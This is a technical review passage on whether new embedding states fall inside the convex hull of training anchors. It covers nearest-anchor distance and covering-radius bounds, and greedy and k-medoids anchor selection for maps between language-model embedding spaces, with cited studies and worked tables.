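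The correction strengthens the main claim of Balestriero and colleagues, since falling inside the hull takes far more data than they state. But it rules out using their formula to decide how many anchors to collect. At d = 30 the formula gives about 1,100, yet in their own experiments most test images still fell outside the hull of 50,000 training images. This is not a strict contradiction, because the theorem is a limit for large d. *Linear and Fisher Separability of Random Points in the d-dimensional Spherical Layer* (2020) treats the two events separately, with a theorem and a simulation for each.

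The expected share of n independent draws that are corners of their hull exactly equals the chance that a new point falls outside the hull of n − 1 others, because any of the draws could count as the new point. The share of anchors that lie outside the hull of the other anchors therefore estimates how often new states of the same kind will fall outside the hull. This estimate requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. For Gaussian points, the equality is a special case of a formula that Kabluchko and Zaporozhets use.

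### Simulations with curves and flat subspaces

Balestriero and colleagues used simulations to show that the chance of a new point falling inside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace containing the data, rather than on the number of coordinates or the number of variables needed to describe a position along the surface where the data lie. They estimated this chance from 500,000 trials in each setting.

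With Gaussian points in 2 to 7 dimensions, the number of samples needed for an even chance that a new point falls inside the hull grew exponentially with dimension. Laura Ruis, who repeated the simulations of Balestriero and colleagues in a blog post, estimates that about 250 samples are needed in 7 dimensions. This is within the range from the depth results, about 120 to 5,100 samples for a state at the typical distance.

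The next simulation drew points from a single curve that bends through all the dimensions. A single number specifies a position on the curve, but the number of samples needed still grew exponentially with the number of coordinates. The last simulation drew points from a 4-dimensional Gaussian placed in a space of 5, 6 or 7 dimensions, and the extra coordinates made no difference. Ruis found the same patterns with far fewer trials, 100 per setting for the curve and 1,000 for the Gaussian. However, six values of the dimension are limited evidence for exponential growth along curves, and the growth rate must depend on the curve.

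A parabola is a worst case among curves because the tangent line at any point has the rest of the curve on one side, so every point has depth zero. A new point on the parabola is outside the hull of any number of samples unless it coincides with one of them, even if there are samples very close to it on both sides.

### Image pixels and learned embeddings

For real data, Balestriero and colleagues measured the share of test images that fell in the hull of the training images in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). They used up to 147 pixel values per image, taken either from a patch at the centre or from a blurred and shrunken copy of the whole image. In both versions, the share fell roughly exponentially as the number of values grew, and was negligible well before all the pixels were in use. The maximum of 147 values is only 19% of an MNIST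 image and under 1% of an ImageNet image.

The share of new images inside the hull fell more steeply for some collections than for others. The paper attributes this to some collections needing fewer principal components, the directions of greatest variation, to account for 90 to 99% of their variance. That cannot be the whole explanation, because rescaling the low-variance directions would change the number of components needed without moving any image into or out of the hull.

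The experiment closest to the anchor problem used embeddings. A ResNet18 network turned each image into a vector of 512 numbers, and the test used 10, 20 or 30 of these coordinates, picked at random. Comparison runs used an untrained ResNet18 and a random linear projection of the pixels. MNIST and CIFAR had 50,000 training images, and ImageNet had a million. The table gives the percentage of test images inside the hull, with the reported spread.

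| Images | Embedding | 10 coordinates | 20 coordinates | 30 coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | trained ResNet18 | 95 ± 2 | 52 ± 17 | 14 ± 12 |
| MNIST | untrained ResNet18 | 94 ± 3 | 21 ± 10 | 0 ± 0 |
| MNIST | random projection | 83 ± 1 | 12 ± 2 | 0 ± 0 |
| CIFAR | trained ResNet18 | 92 ± 2 | 21 ± 8 | 0 ± 0 |
| CIFAR | untrained ResNet18 | 88 ± 4 | 23 ± 8 | 0 ± 0 |
| CIFAR | random projection | 89 ± 1 | 41 ± 0 | 15 ± 0 |
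| ImageNet | trained ResNet18 | 90 ± 2 | 26 ± 3 | 1 ± 0 |
| ImageNet | untrained ResNet18 | 91 ± 1 | 30 ± 1 | 3 ± 0 |
| ImageNet | random projection | 81 ± 4 | 48 ± 1 | 22 ± 1 |

For 50,000 Gaussian samples, the averaged depth bounds are 95%, 46% and 6%. Most of the MNIST and CIFAR results are below or close to these. The clearest exception is the random projection of CIFAR, with 15% of points inside the hull at 30 coordinates, probably because photographs differ in contrast and the low-contrast ones lie unusually close to the centre. Training the network raised the share inside for MNIST at 20 and 30 coordinates, but not for CIFAR.

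Using all 512 coordinates instead of 30 could not raise the percentages of images inside the hull. Any weights that reproduce a vector in all 512 coordinates also reproduce it in any 30 of them, so an image outside the hull in 30 coordinates is also outside in the full space. The experiment did not measure prediction error, so it cannot by itself show whether being outside the hull increases that error.

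Balestriero and colleagues say that new samples almost never fall inside the hull above about 100 dimensions, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* repeats this figure. For Gaussian data, the threshold depends on the number of anchors, n. New points go from mostly inside the hull to mostly outside at roughly d = 2 ln n, which is about 22 dimensions for 50,000 anchors and 28 for a million. A threshold of 100 dimensions would require about 5 × 10²¹ anchors. By the same formula, the 12,800 anchors of Sadeghi and Becker's map give a threshold of about 19 dimensions, far below the 4,096 of its source space.

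## Whether almost all high-dimensional inference is extrapolation

Balestriero and colleagues use the rarity of new points inside the hull to attack a common belief, that a model predicts well where it interpolates and badly where it extrapolates. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model extrapolates whenever its input lies outside the convex hull of the training points.
2. In high dimension, new inputs almost always lie outside that hull.
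3. This is true of the vectors that trained networks compute as well as of raw pixels.
4. Models nevertheless predict well on these inputs, in some tasks better than people do.
5. Therefore, whether an input lies inside the hull does not indicate how well a model will predict there.

The conclusion rejects only one yes-or-no test. It does not show that models already extrapolate successfully and so deserve trust far from their data, though the paper's title is easy to read that way. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so they were outside the hull but not unusual.

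Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, measured how far test images lie outside the hull of the training set. For CIFAR-10, the distance ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter. The average was 10%, less than a third of the average distance between two training images. However, a network trained on everyday objects can label an image from another field, such as a radiology image of a liver, as a truck with 100% confidence. Yousefzadeh and Mollick therefore speak of extrapolation only within the scope that the training data define.

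The argument for the modest conclusion also has a gap. When every test point is outside the hull, hull status cannot separate good predictions from bad ones. Good predictions there refute the idea that leaving the hull ruins a prediction, but they don't show whether the model would do even better on points inside. Only data with many points both inside and outside the hull can settle that.

### Rival definitions and an exception

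Some authors reject the hull definition. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) takes interpolation to mean prediction in regions where the training data are sufficiently dense, and warns that flexible methods often get worse quickly outside those regions. François Chollet prefers to define interpolation in terms of the data manifold. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, his view and the hull view are probably both right, but networks are likely to do badly beyond the manifold.

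Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, relate the error on new data to the error on old data through a term that measures how close the new data are to the old. They do not use the words "interpolation" or "extrapolation". Their bounds do not assume random sampling. They use statistical assumptions only afterwards, to establish when the closeness term is small.

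The choice of definition matters to engineers who search for the best input to a learned function, because they often confine the search to a region where they trust the function. Some use the convex hull of the training points. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) cites Balestriero and colleagues to suggest that the hull is too small in high dimensions, and discusses an enlarged hull as an alternative.

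The premise that new inputs almost always lie outside the hull holds for images but not for every dataset. In a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, Yousefzadeh and Mollick found that 46% of test points were inside the hull and the rest were outside it by an average of only 1.5% of its diameter. Deep networks have shown no advantage over simple models on this dataset. Yousefzadeh and Mollick suggest that deep networks gain their advantage on tasks that require more extrapolation. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because FICO's tabular data and CIFAR-10's photographs also differ in almost every other way.

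### Learned embeddings and curved coordinates

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) disputes the premise about learned embeddings. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers with 128 units in the last hidden layer, just before the class scores. Bonnasse-Gahot trained autoencoders, which compress their input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it, to reproduce the 128 activations from 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, and then fed the reconstructions back into the unchanged classifier.

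With 8 coordinates, and sometimes with 4, the classifier was about as accurate as before, and the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 16 coordinates, about half did. The more accurate classifiers needed fewer coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that such networks interpolate, even by the hull definition.

Both conclusions can be correct, because the autoencoder's coordinates are nonlinear functions of the original 128. A one-to-one affine map doesn't change which points are inside the hull, but a nonlinear change of coordinates can. For example, a new state at t = 1 on a line is inside the hull of anchors at t = 0 and t = 2. If we describe each point by the pair (t, t²) instead, the anchors are at (0, 0) and (2, 4), and their hull is the line segment between them. The new state is at (1, 1), which is outside the hull because the segment passes through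 (1, 2).

The same issue may explain an experiment by Gary Marcus, recounted in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. A network trained on even numbers to return its input succeeded on nearby even numbers but produced nonsense for odd ones. By value, 7 lies between 6 and 8, but in binary it ends in 1, while every even number ends in 0, so the last digit never varied during training. If the network received its numbers in binary, a hull test on their values would have missed the problem.

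For a translation map, hull membership matters in the coordinates where the map is affine. The guarantee for states inside the hull relied on each state's prediction being a weighted average of the predictions at the anchors, with the same weights that give the state as an average of the anchors. This holds in the source space but generally fails in an autoencoder's coordinates.

If the target is t, the two anchors at (0, 0) and (2, 4) have targets 0 and 2. Minimum-norm least squares then predicts 0.6 at (1, 1), where the true value is 1. The map is off by 0.4 even though the new state is halfway between the anchors in t and the relation is exactly linear. This happens because two anchors determine the slope only along the line that joins them, and the new state is off that line. A third anchor anywhere else on the curve would remove the error.

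Bonnasse-Gahot's count of 4 to 8 dimensions is also probably too low for translation. The autoencoder only had to preserve enough information to tell ten classes apart. A translation map must predict hundreds or thousands of target coordinates, many of which may depend on details that a ten-way classifier can ignore.

Yousefzadeh had anticipated the objection that networks learn a low-dimensional manifold on which they interpolate, and reported finding no such manifold. All CIFAR-10 test images were outside the training set's hull even in a trained network's 64-dimensional last hidden layer. But this result cannot rule out a curved manifold, because points along a single curve can also lie outside one another's hull. Sixty-four dimensions is also well above the threshold of about 22 for 50,000 Gaussian points.

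Two-dimensional plots mislead in the opposite direction, by making extrapolation look like interpolation. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to plot the corners of a high-dimensional cube in two dimensions. Many corners appear to lie among the others in the plots, although none is inside the convex hull of the rest.

The manifold picture may not suit language models at all. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) studied the vectors that several open models assign to tokens, the words and word fragments they read. They tested whether the region around each token is smooth and fairly flat, as it would be on a manifold, and the test often rejected this. Translation maps often use hidden states computed from whole texts rather than these input vectors, so the result raises doubts about the manifold picture for such maps but does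 not refute it.

### Proximity predicts accuracy better than membership

The test set in Bonnasse-Gahot's 16-coordinate case has many points both inside and outside the hull, which the argument had lacked. Bonnasse-Gahot used logistic regression to predict whether the classifier would be right about an image from hull membership, distance to the nearest training image, and the interaction of the two. Distance contributed most, and the classifier was more often right about closer images.

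For the simplest networks on MNIST, membership in the hull also improved the odds, but it did not do so reliably across the other networks and datasets. Points inside the hull were closer to training images on average, so membership could appear to predict accuracy even if only distance mattered. The one exception to the pattern was the simple networks trained on CIFAR-10, which were poor classifiers and departed from it for some measures of distance.

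Research on atoms is a closer parallel to translation maps because it also uses ridge regression on high-dimensional vectors. Each vector describes an atom's surroundings, and the regression predicts energies and forces that would otherwise require slow quantum-mechanical calculations. Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, tested hull membership in three collections. They compared 54 forms of ice with a training set of liquid water, held out random structures of six elements, and compared clusters of 13 gold atoms simulated at different temperatures.

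Zeni and colleagues described each atom's surroundings by its first few principal components, then increased the number of components. Every test point was inside the training set's hull with two components, but almost none was with 10 to 20. Copper, nickel, germanium and silicon at first seemed to be exceptions, but their test sets contained surroundings identical to some in the training set. Once these were removed, the share of test points inside the hull fell to zero at around 15 components for all six elements. Duplicate texts in a pool of anchors would inflate the number of points counted as inside the hull in the same way.

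The ridge models reached their best accuracy only with enough components to put most test points outside the hull. This is better evidence against the hull test than high accuracy alone, because keeping the points inside would have meant using fewer components and losing information that reduced the error.

The error did follow the *local sampling density*, an estimate of how thickly the training points lie around a test point x:

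ρ(x) = (k − 1)/(nV), with V = ωrᵐ

Here n is the number of training points, r is the distance from x to its k-th nearest training point, and V is the volume of the ball with that radius. The exponent m is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary locally, and ω is the volume of an m-dimensional ball of radius 1. Zeni and colleagues estimate m from the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. For each test point, they choose k so that the density is roughly constant over the k neighbours.

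In the six-element and gold collections, the average error in the predicted forces rose as the density fell. Individual errors varied considerably, with a standard deviation of about half the mean among test points of similar density. Two other measures tracked the error about as well as density did: the logarithm of the distance to the nearest training point, and the disagreement among five ridge models, each fitted to a random 80% of the data.

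The near tie between density and distance is not surprising. Taking logarithms of the density formula gives

log ρ(x) = log((k − 1)/(nω)) − m log r

For fixed k and m, a lower density means a larger distance to the k-th neighbour, so density and distance rank test points identically. The formula adds a scale that accounts for the number of training points and the intrinsic dimension. Kernel density estimation, a standard method that ignores the intrinsic dimension, produced extremely small densities that were only weakly related to error.

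Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, also favour density over the hull, which classifies most of a high-dimensional space as out of distribution. Their review shares an author with the study by Zeni and colleagues, but it also cites other groups, one of which found larger errors and less trustworthy uncertainty estimates for materials unlike the training data.

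The review also cautions that density depends on how the vectors represent the atoms, and that its relation to error varies with the system and the model. It adds that measures computed from inputs alone do not capture how rough the target is. Activity cliffs in chemistry, where two molecules of similar structure have very different properties, are an example of such roughness. For translation maps, the counterpart is the curvature g(x).

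Density can also explain why models succeed on inputs that only seem new. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, removed every material containing a given element from the training data and predicted the energies of those materials. On one large database, a neural network reached an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements.

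Across more than 700 tests of this general kind, most test materials were in regions that the training data covered well. In the tests with poor results, most of the materials were outside those regions, and more training data helped little or even did harm. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) reports a similar pattern for networks that write programs. Among problems outside their training distribution, the ones they solved were significantly closer to the training data.

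### What the inside of the hull contains

Yousefzadeh and Mollick also replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the nearest point in the hull. This lowered a trained network's accuracy from above 90% to 33%.

Yousefzadeh found that the change needed to move an image to the hull mostly affects the part that shows the object, so it removes much of what identifies the image. The result is a blend of training images that people, too, would often find hard to recognise. The interior of a hull can therefore contain many points unlike any real input. In a translation problem, a weighted average of anchor vectors may likewise not match any text that anyone would write. The experiment does not show that models do badly on real inputs that lie inside the hull.

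Distance to the hull gives information that membership alone does not. Yousefzadeh reports that, in earlier work with Huang, classifying MNIST test images by their distances to the hulls of the ten digit classes was more than 98.5% accurate. Distance to the MNIST hull also separates most digits from CIFAR-10 photographs. But what the distance means depends on the representation. In pixel space, the CIFAR-10 images farthest from the hull are mainly very white or very black, whereas in the network's last hidden layer they are images that seem to resemble little in the training set.

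### When prediction far from the data can succeed

Whether a prediction far from the data will be right depends on the relation to be learned, so it can't be determined from distance or density. The usual guarantees bound the test error by the error on the training distribution plus a penalty for the gap between the training and test distributions. If the training data fill a cube of side 1 in d dimensions, widening each side by δ adds a gap of about δ√d, so the guarantee soon becomes useless as d grows.

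Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, prove much stronger guarantees for holomorphic functions, which are smooth enough to equal a convergent power series near every point. They fit a model to m samples from a cube on which every coordinate runs from −1 to 1, and then bound its error on a larger cube, on which every coordinate runs from −w to w. Without noise, and apart from logarithmic factors, the error shrinks like m^(1 − 1/p) for some p between 0 and 1 if

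[(w + √(w² − 1))^(2/p − 1) − 1]·B < ε

B adds up how strongly the function depends on each coordinate, and ε is an allowance that reflects how smooth the function is. The influence of later coordinates must also fall off fast enough. With p = ½, B must be below 0.36ε to widen the cube by 10%, and below 0.06ε to widen it by 50%. More data can therefore make the error on the larger cube arbitrarily small, but only for functions that are smooth enough, and the positions of the training points give no information about B or ε.

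An experiment in *Exactness at Inference* (2026) uses a periodic law, with training data covering 61% of one period. Subtracting whole periods brings 56% of the distant test queries back into the training range, so the training data already determine their answers. A formula with the periodicity built in was accurate to about 10⁻¹⁶ on these queries, but six neural networks failed on them as badly as on the other queries.

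A detector based on distance to the nearest training point rejected all the distant queries, including those with known answers. The answerable queries were farther from the data on average than the rest (1.16 versus 0.82).

### Consequences for translation maps

If the true relation between two embedding spaces is affine and the anchors vary in every direction of the source space, noise is the only source of error in a least-squares affine map. If that noise has mean zero at every source vector, the map is unbiased at every state, however far outside the anchors' hull. The variance from anchor noise grows with leverage, but it changes smoothly across the hull's boundary.

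A ridge map is biased even when the relation is affine, because it pulls predictions towards the anchors' mean target vector. The bias doubles when a state is twice as far from the anchors' mean in the same direction. It is also present inside the anchors' convex hull and does not jump at the boundary.

A linear map can be wrong even inside the hull if the true relation is curved. For example, if the anchors are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the target is x², the least-squares line is flat at a height of ⅓, so it is off by ⅓ at x = 0.

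| New state | Position | True value | Prediction | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | inside | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.58 | inside | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | on the boundary | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1.1 | outside | 1.21 | 0.33 | 0.88 |

The error is already large before the state reaches the boundary and keeps growing smoothly beyond it.

Sadeghi and Becker's map from Llama to Gemma was far more accurate on Wikipedia texts than on TruthfulQA. Almost all new states from both sources are probably outside the hull of the map's anchors, so hull membership cannot explain the difference in accuracy.

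A simpler explanation for the success on Wikipedia is that those texts came from the same source as the anchors. The map's errors on a random sample of them therefore estimate its average error on all such texts, whether or not they lie inside the hull. This estimate no longer applies when new states come from another source, which is when a coverage criterion would be useful.

For affine maps, high local density does not guarantee a small error either. In the x² example, adding anchors can raise the density without limit everywhere between −1 and 1, but the error at zero stays at 0.33. A flexible model would use the extra anchors to follow the curve, which a straight line cannot do. Density still tracked the error of the ridge models that Zeni and colleagues fitted, perhaps because least squares minimises total error and so fits best where most training points are.

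## Covering radius and distance to the nearest anchor

In the experiments of Bonnasse-Gahot and of Zeni and colleagues, errors followed the distance to the nearest training point more closely than they followed hull membership. The same quantity for a translation map is the nearest-anchor distance of a new state x:

r(x) = the smallest of ‖x − x₁‖, …, ‖x − xₙ‖

Two statistics summarize r(x), the distance from a state x to its nearest anchor, over a collection of states such as the pool or a batch of new texts. The covering radius is the largest r(x) in the collection, so balls of that radius around the anchors contain every state in it. The mean distance is the average of r(x) over the collection. Both statistics depend on both the collection and the anchors. For example, a set of Wikipedia anchors can have a small covering radius over a pool of Wikipedia sentences and a large one over answers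 to TruthfulQA questions.

### A bound from the triangle inequality

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it stretches the distance between two points. Let f(x) now be the whole target vector without its noise, let K_f be the Lipschitz constant of f, and let K_M be that of the fitted map M. If a is the anchor nearest to x, the triangle inequality splits the error at x into three steps, from M(x) to M(a), from M(a) to f(a), and from f(a) to f(x):

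‖M(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ‖M(x) − M(a)‖ + ‖M(a) − f(a)‖ + ‖f(a) − f(x)‖

The first step is at most K_M·r(x) and the last is at most K_f·r(x), which gives

error at x ≤ error at a + (K_M + K_f)·r(x)

This holds inside and outside the hull and for any fitting method, including neural networks. For an affine map, K_M is the largest singular value of W, and for an orthogonal map it is 1. K_f is unknown. Without noise, the ratio ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖/‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ for any pair of anchors can't exceed K_f, so the anchors give a lower limit. K_f may be higher than that limit because the relation may be steeper where there are no anchors.

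The error at an anchor a also differs from the residual, which is the gap between the map's prediction and the anchor's recorded target vector. If a map fits every anchor exactly, its residuals are zero, but its error at each anchor equals the noise in that anchor's recorded target.

The bound can be very loose. If the true relation is affine and the map matches it exactly, the error is zero everywhere, but the bound grows with distance. How fast the error can grow depends on the Lipschitz constant of M − f, which is at most K_M + K_f and may be far smaller.

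In the six-anchor example, the map predicts zero for the curved target coordinate x₁x₂, so K_M and the error at every anchor are both 0. The slope of x₁x₂ is at most 3 in a region that contains all the anchors and new states, so the bound is 3r(x).

| State | Nearest-anchor distance | Bound on error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.71 | 2.14 | 0.25 |
| R (0, 0, 1) | 0.90 | 2.70 | 0 |
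| Q (3, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0 |
| S (0.9, 0.9, 0) | 1.28 | 3.83 | 0.81 |

S passes the hull test but has the largest distance and error. R ranks as safer than Q, even though R is much more exposed to noise in the anchors. The bounds at P and S are several times the curvature bounds of 0.75 and 0.99, because a limit on slope constrains the map less than a limit on curvature.

There is some evidence that K_f is moderate at short range between real models. In *Vector Linking via Cross-Model Local Isometric Consistency*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) study models with contrastive training, which pulls versions of the same input together and pushes unrelated inputs apart. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, the distance between two nearby inputs in one such model is a constant multiple of their distance in another, up to an error that shrinks with the square of the distance.

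They also sorted pairs of texts into bands by distance in a Mistral embedding space and, within each band, correlated those distances with the distances in an OpenAI space. On ArguAna, a collection of arguments, the correlation was above 0.8 for pairs closer than about 0.57, which for vectors of length one means a cosine similarity above about 0.84. It fell to nearly zero for distant pairs. This suggests that a distant anchor gives little information about exactly where a new state's target vector lies. It does not show that long distances are unrelated overall, because distances vary little within a narrow band. The correlation was much weaker for models without contrastive training.

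### The number of anchors needed for a small radius

Suppose the states could lie anywhere in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. A ball of radius 0.5 has (½)^d of its volume, so putting every possible state within 0.5 of an anchor takes at least 2^d anchors. That is about a thousand anchors at d = 10, a billion at d = 30 and 10³⁰ at d = 100.

By the same argument, n anchors leave a covering radius of at least n^(−1/d). With 12,800 anchors, the number used to fit Sadeghi and Becker's map, the bound is 0.39 at d = 10, 0.91 at d = 100 and 0.998 at d = 4,096. For comparison, a single anchor at the centre gives a radius of 1. At d = 30, at most about one part in 80,000 of the ball's volume lies within 0.5 of any of the 12,800 anchors, so almost all of the ball is farther than that from every anchor.

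Because real embeddings do not fill a ball, nearest-anchor distance has an advantage over the hull. The number of anchors needed for a given covering radius depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, even when the data lie on a curved surface. A curve of length 10 needs ten evenly spaced anchors for a covering radius of 0.5, regardless of how many dimensions it bends through. But a new point on such a curve may be outside the hull however many anchors there are, as on the parabola.

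If the states vary independently in many directions, however, a typical state is almost equally far from all the anchors. With 12,800 Gaussian anchors that have equal spread in 4,096 directions, the nearest anchor is only about 4% closer than the average one.

### Farthest-point and k-medoids selection

When an engineer can choose which inputs to use as anchors, the natural aim is a small covering radius over the pool. Finding the best n anchors for this is known as the k-centre problem. Checking every possible set is out of the question for a pool of any size, but a simple greedy method comes within a factor of two of the best radius. The method, which *QDSB* (2026) sets out as an algorithm, has several names, including farthest-point selection and greedy k-centre:

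1. Take any input in the pool as the first anchor.
2. For every input in the pool, compute the distance to its nearest anchor so far.
3. Add the input for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are n anchors.

Each round computes only the distances to the newest anchor, so selecting n anchors takes about n distance computations per input in the pool.

Teofilo Gonzalez proved the factor of two in 1985. Let r be the final covering radius and p an input at distance r from its nearest anchor. Every anchor after the first was at least r from all earlier ones, because otherwise p would have been farther from them and the method would have chosen p instead. The n anchors and p are therefore n + 1 points, all at least r apart. For any other set of n anchors, with covering radius s, two of these n + 1 points must share the same nearest anchor. Both are within s of it,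 so they are at most 2s apart, and r ≤ 2s.

The result also helps in deciding how many anchors to use. If farthest-point selection of 400 anchors leaves a covering radius of 1.0, no choice of 400 anchors from that pool can bring the radius below 0.5.

The six-anchor example shows which points the method tends to pick. Starting from (2, 0, 0), with the six anchors and the four new states in one pool, it adds (−2, 0, 0), then (0, 2, 0) and (0, −2, 0), then R and finally S. It leaves out the two anchors that are close together on the third axis, and the covering radius over the ten points falls from 1.28 to 1.10. A linear map still could not follow the curve, but with S as an anchor the engineer would see the misfit, since the target value at S is 0.81 and the earlier map predicted zero.

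A single outlier can determine the covering radius, which is one argument for reducing the mean distance instead. Averaging the triangle bound over a collection gives

average error ≤ average error at the nearest anchors + (K_M + K_f)·(mean distance)

where each anchor's error counts once for every state nearest to it. The covering radius limits the worst error in the collection, and the mean distance limits the average error. Greedy k-medoids selection adds, in each round, the input that lowers the mean distance most. K-means selection is similar. It divides the pool into n clusters with the smallest total squared distance to their centres, then takes the input nearest each centre as an anchor. Both methods put more anchors where the pool is dense, whereas farthest-point selection ignores density.

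### How the metric changes the ranking

All these quantities depend on the distance metric. The next table gives the nearest-anchor distances in the six-anchor example under three metrics. The scaled version divides each coordinate by the anchors' standard deviation along that axis, which is 1.15 for the first two axes and 0.058 for the third. The cosine version first scales every vector to length one.

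| State | Euclidean | Scaled | Cosine | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.71 | 1.37 | 0.77 | 0.25 |
| Q | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0.90 | 15.6 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 1.28 | 1.23 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Scaling the axes moves R from second nearest to by far the most distant and swaps the ranks of P and S. Under the cosine metric, Q and R each have distance zero to an anchor in the same direction from the origin, and P and S are tied. This happens to separate the states with errors from those without, but only because the relation is linear along the axes. The cosine metric ignores distance from the origin, so it doesn't reflect that S lies farther out than P, or that R lies ten times as far out as the anchors on its axis.

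The triangle bound holds in any metric, but K_M and K_f change with the distances. In a good metric, equal distances in the source space correspond to roughly equal changes in the target vector, so the choice of metric depends on the relation the map is supposed to learn.

Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, derive a metric from a network that takes the embedding as its input. The distance between two vectors is the total change in the network's output along the straight line between them. They tested relative representations that used this distance to the anchors instead of cosine similarity. They matched bird photographs between models and averaged the reciprocal of the correct match's rank, so a perfect score is 1. The score was 0.09 with cosine similarity and 0.33 with the new distance, computed from a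 network trained to tell individual images apart. Scores varied widely between pairs of models, and the test measured matching rather than coverage, but the result shows that the choice of metric can make a large difference.

The threshold for "far" is also a choice. If the anchors are a random sample of the pool, the distance from each anchor to its nearest other anchor shows what is normal for states from that pool. Farthest-point anchors are unsuitable for this comparison because farthest-point selection spaces them apart, so almost any new state would look close.

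### The bound behind core-set selection

The covering radius became a popular criterion in active learning, where a researcher decides which examples people should label. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, proposed choosing images so as to minimise the covering radius of the pool, an approach known as core-set selection. They justified it with a bound on the gap between a classifier's average loss (its penalty for wrong predictions) on the whole pool and on the labelled images:

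gap ≤ r(λ₁ + λ₂LC) + L√(ln(1/γ)/(2N))

Here r is the covering radius, N the size of the pool, C the number of classes, L the largest possible loss, and λ₁ and λ₂ the Lipschitz constants of the loss and of the class probabilities. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − γ. It does not include the number of labels, so a new label improves the bound only if it lowers the radius. Sener and Savarese assumed zero loss on the labelled images, which they admitted was not entirely realistic. They reported that their method beat earlier ones by a large margin on image classification.

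Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, found that the proof requires the loss at a labelled image to be zero for every label the image could have had, not only for the label observed. This matters when labels are partly random. Suppose every image has one of two labels with equal probability, and the classifier gives every image the label of the single image it has seen. Its training loss and both Lipschitz constants are zero, so the bound on the gap is close to zero for a large pool, but the actual gap is about one half. It is easy to make the same mistake of relying on zero training loss with a translation map that reproduces all its anchors, including their noise.

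Equilbey also asked how small the radius must be for the bound to be informative, meaning lower than the largest possible loss. Let Δ be the smallest distance between two differently labeled images in the pool. If each image has a definite label, a class probability changes from 0 to 1 over the distance Δ, so λ₂ is at least 1/Δ. The original bound is then informative only if r is below Δ/C.

For 2,000 MNIST digits compared by their pixels, Δ/C is 0.38, but the two closest images in the pool are 1.45 apart. A radius as small as 0.38 is therefore possible only if every image is labelled. Equilbey's version of the bound removes the factor C but still requires r to be below Δ. When r is below Δ, giving each image the label of its nearest labelled neighbour classifies the whole pool correctly, so the bound is not needed.

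The next table shows the share of the pool that had to be labelled to reach the scale Δ. The ranges cover eight ways of measuring distance between MNIST images, from raw pixels to features learned by a network.

| Pool | Covering radius below Δ, any selection | Covering radius below Δ, farthest-point | Mean distance below Δ, k-medoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit images (1,297) | at least 3.3% | 53.9% | 6.9% |
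| MNIST (2,000) | at least 8.6–40.8% | 87.7–93.3% | 20.8–35.8% |

Getting the mean distance below Δ takes far fewer labels, because a few isolated images no longer matter. However, a mean below Δ is necessary but not sufficient. None of the bounds computable without the pool's labels was informative in any of Equilbey's runs on images.

A similar test applies to translation maps, whose targets usually change gradually instead of jumping between classes. A bound on a map's error is of little use unless it is below the error from always predicting the anchors' mean target vector. Suppose the map and the true relation both preserve distances, so that K_M = K_f = 1, and let σ be the typical distance of a vector from the mean in either space. The bound is then at least 2r(x), so r(x) must be below σ/2 to pass this test. Two random vectors are typically about 1.4σ apart, so the distance to the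 nearest anchor can be at most just over a third of the typical distance to a random one.

For Gaussian states spread equally over m directions, the chance that a given anchor lies within σ/2 of a typical state is at most about e^(−0.7m). With 12,800 anchors, the expected number that close falls below one at about 13 directions, fewer than the roughly 19 at which new states mostly fall outside the hull. The bound is therefore unlikely to certify a real translation map. Nearest-anchor distance may still be useful for ranking states, but this has to be tested empirically.

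Equilbey also tested the covering radius as a way to rank selections. Each run started with 20 random labelled points, added as many as 128 more by random sampling, farthest-point selection or greedy k-medoids, and then fitted a simple classifier. Farthest-point selection gave the smallest covering radius. On MNIST, however, it gave a larger mean distance to the nearest labelled image than random sampling did, because it chose isolated images and left most of the pool farther from any labelled one. Its classifier was also less accurate than the one from random sampling under the four metrics not learned from labels.

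K-medoids was more accurate than random sampling on both image pools under every metric. On an artificial pool with two overlapping classes, the choice of method made little difference. When Equilbey retrained a small network after each batch of labels and measured distances inside it, farthest-point selection also beat random sampling on the images, so the case against the covering radius depends on the representation. These results are all for classifiers with at most 148 labels. They do not show which anchors suit a translation map, though the problem with isolated points should also arise there.

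*DriftXpress* (2026) reports a similar advantage for average coverage in training image generators. K-means gave the best images on CIFAR-10 among four ways to choose reference points, including random sampling and farthest-point selection. The method depends on averages over the data, so farthest-point selection, which targets the worst case, had little benefit.

### Comparisons of anchor-selection rules

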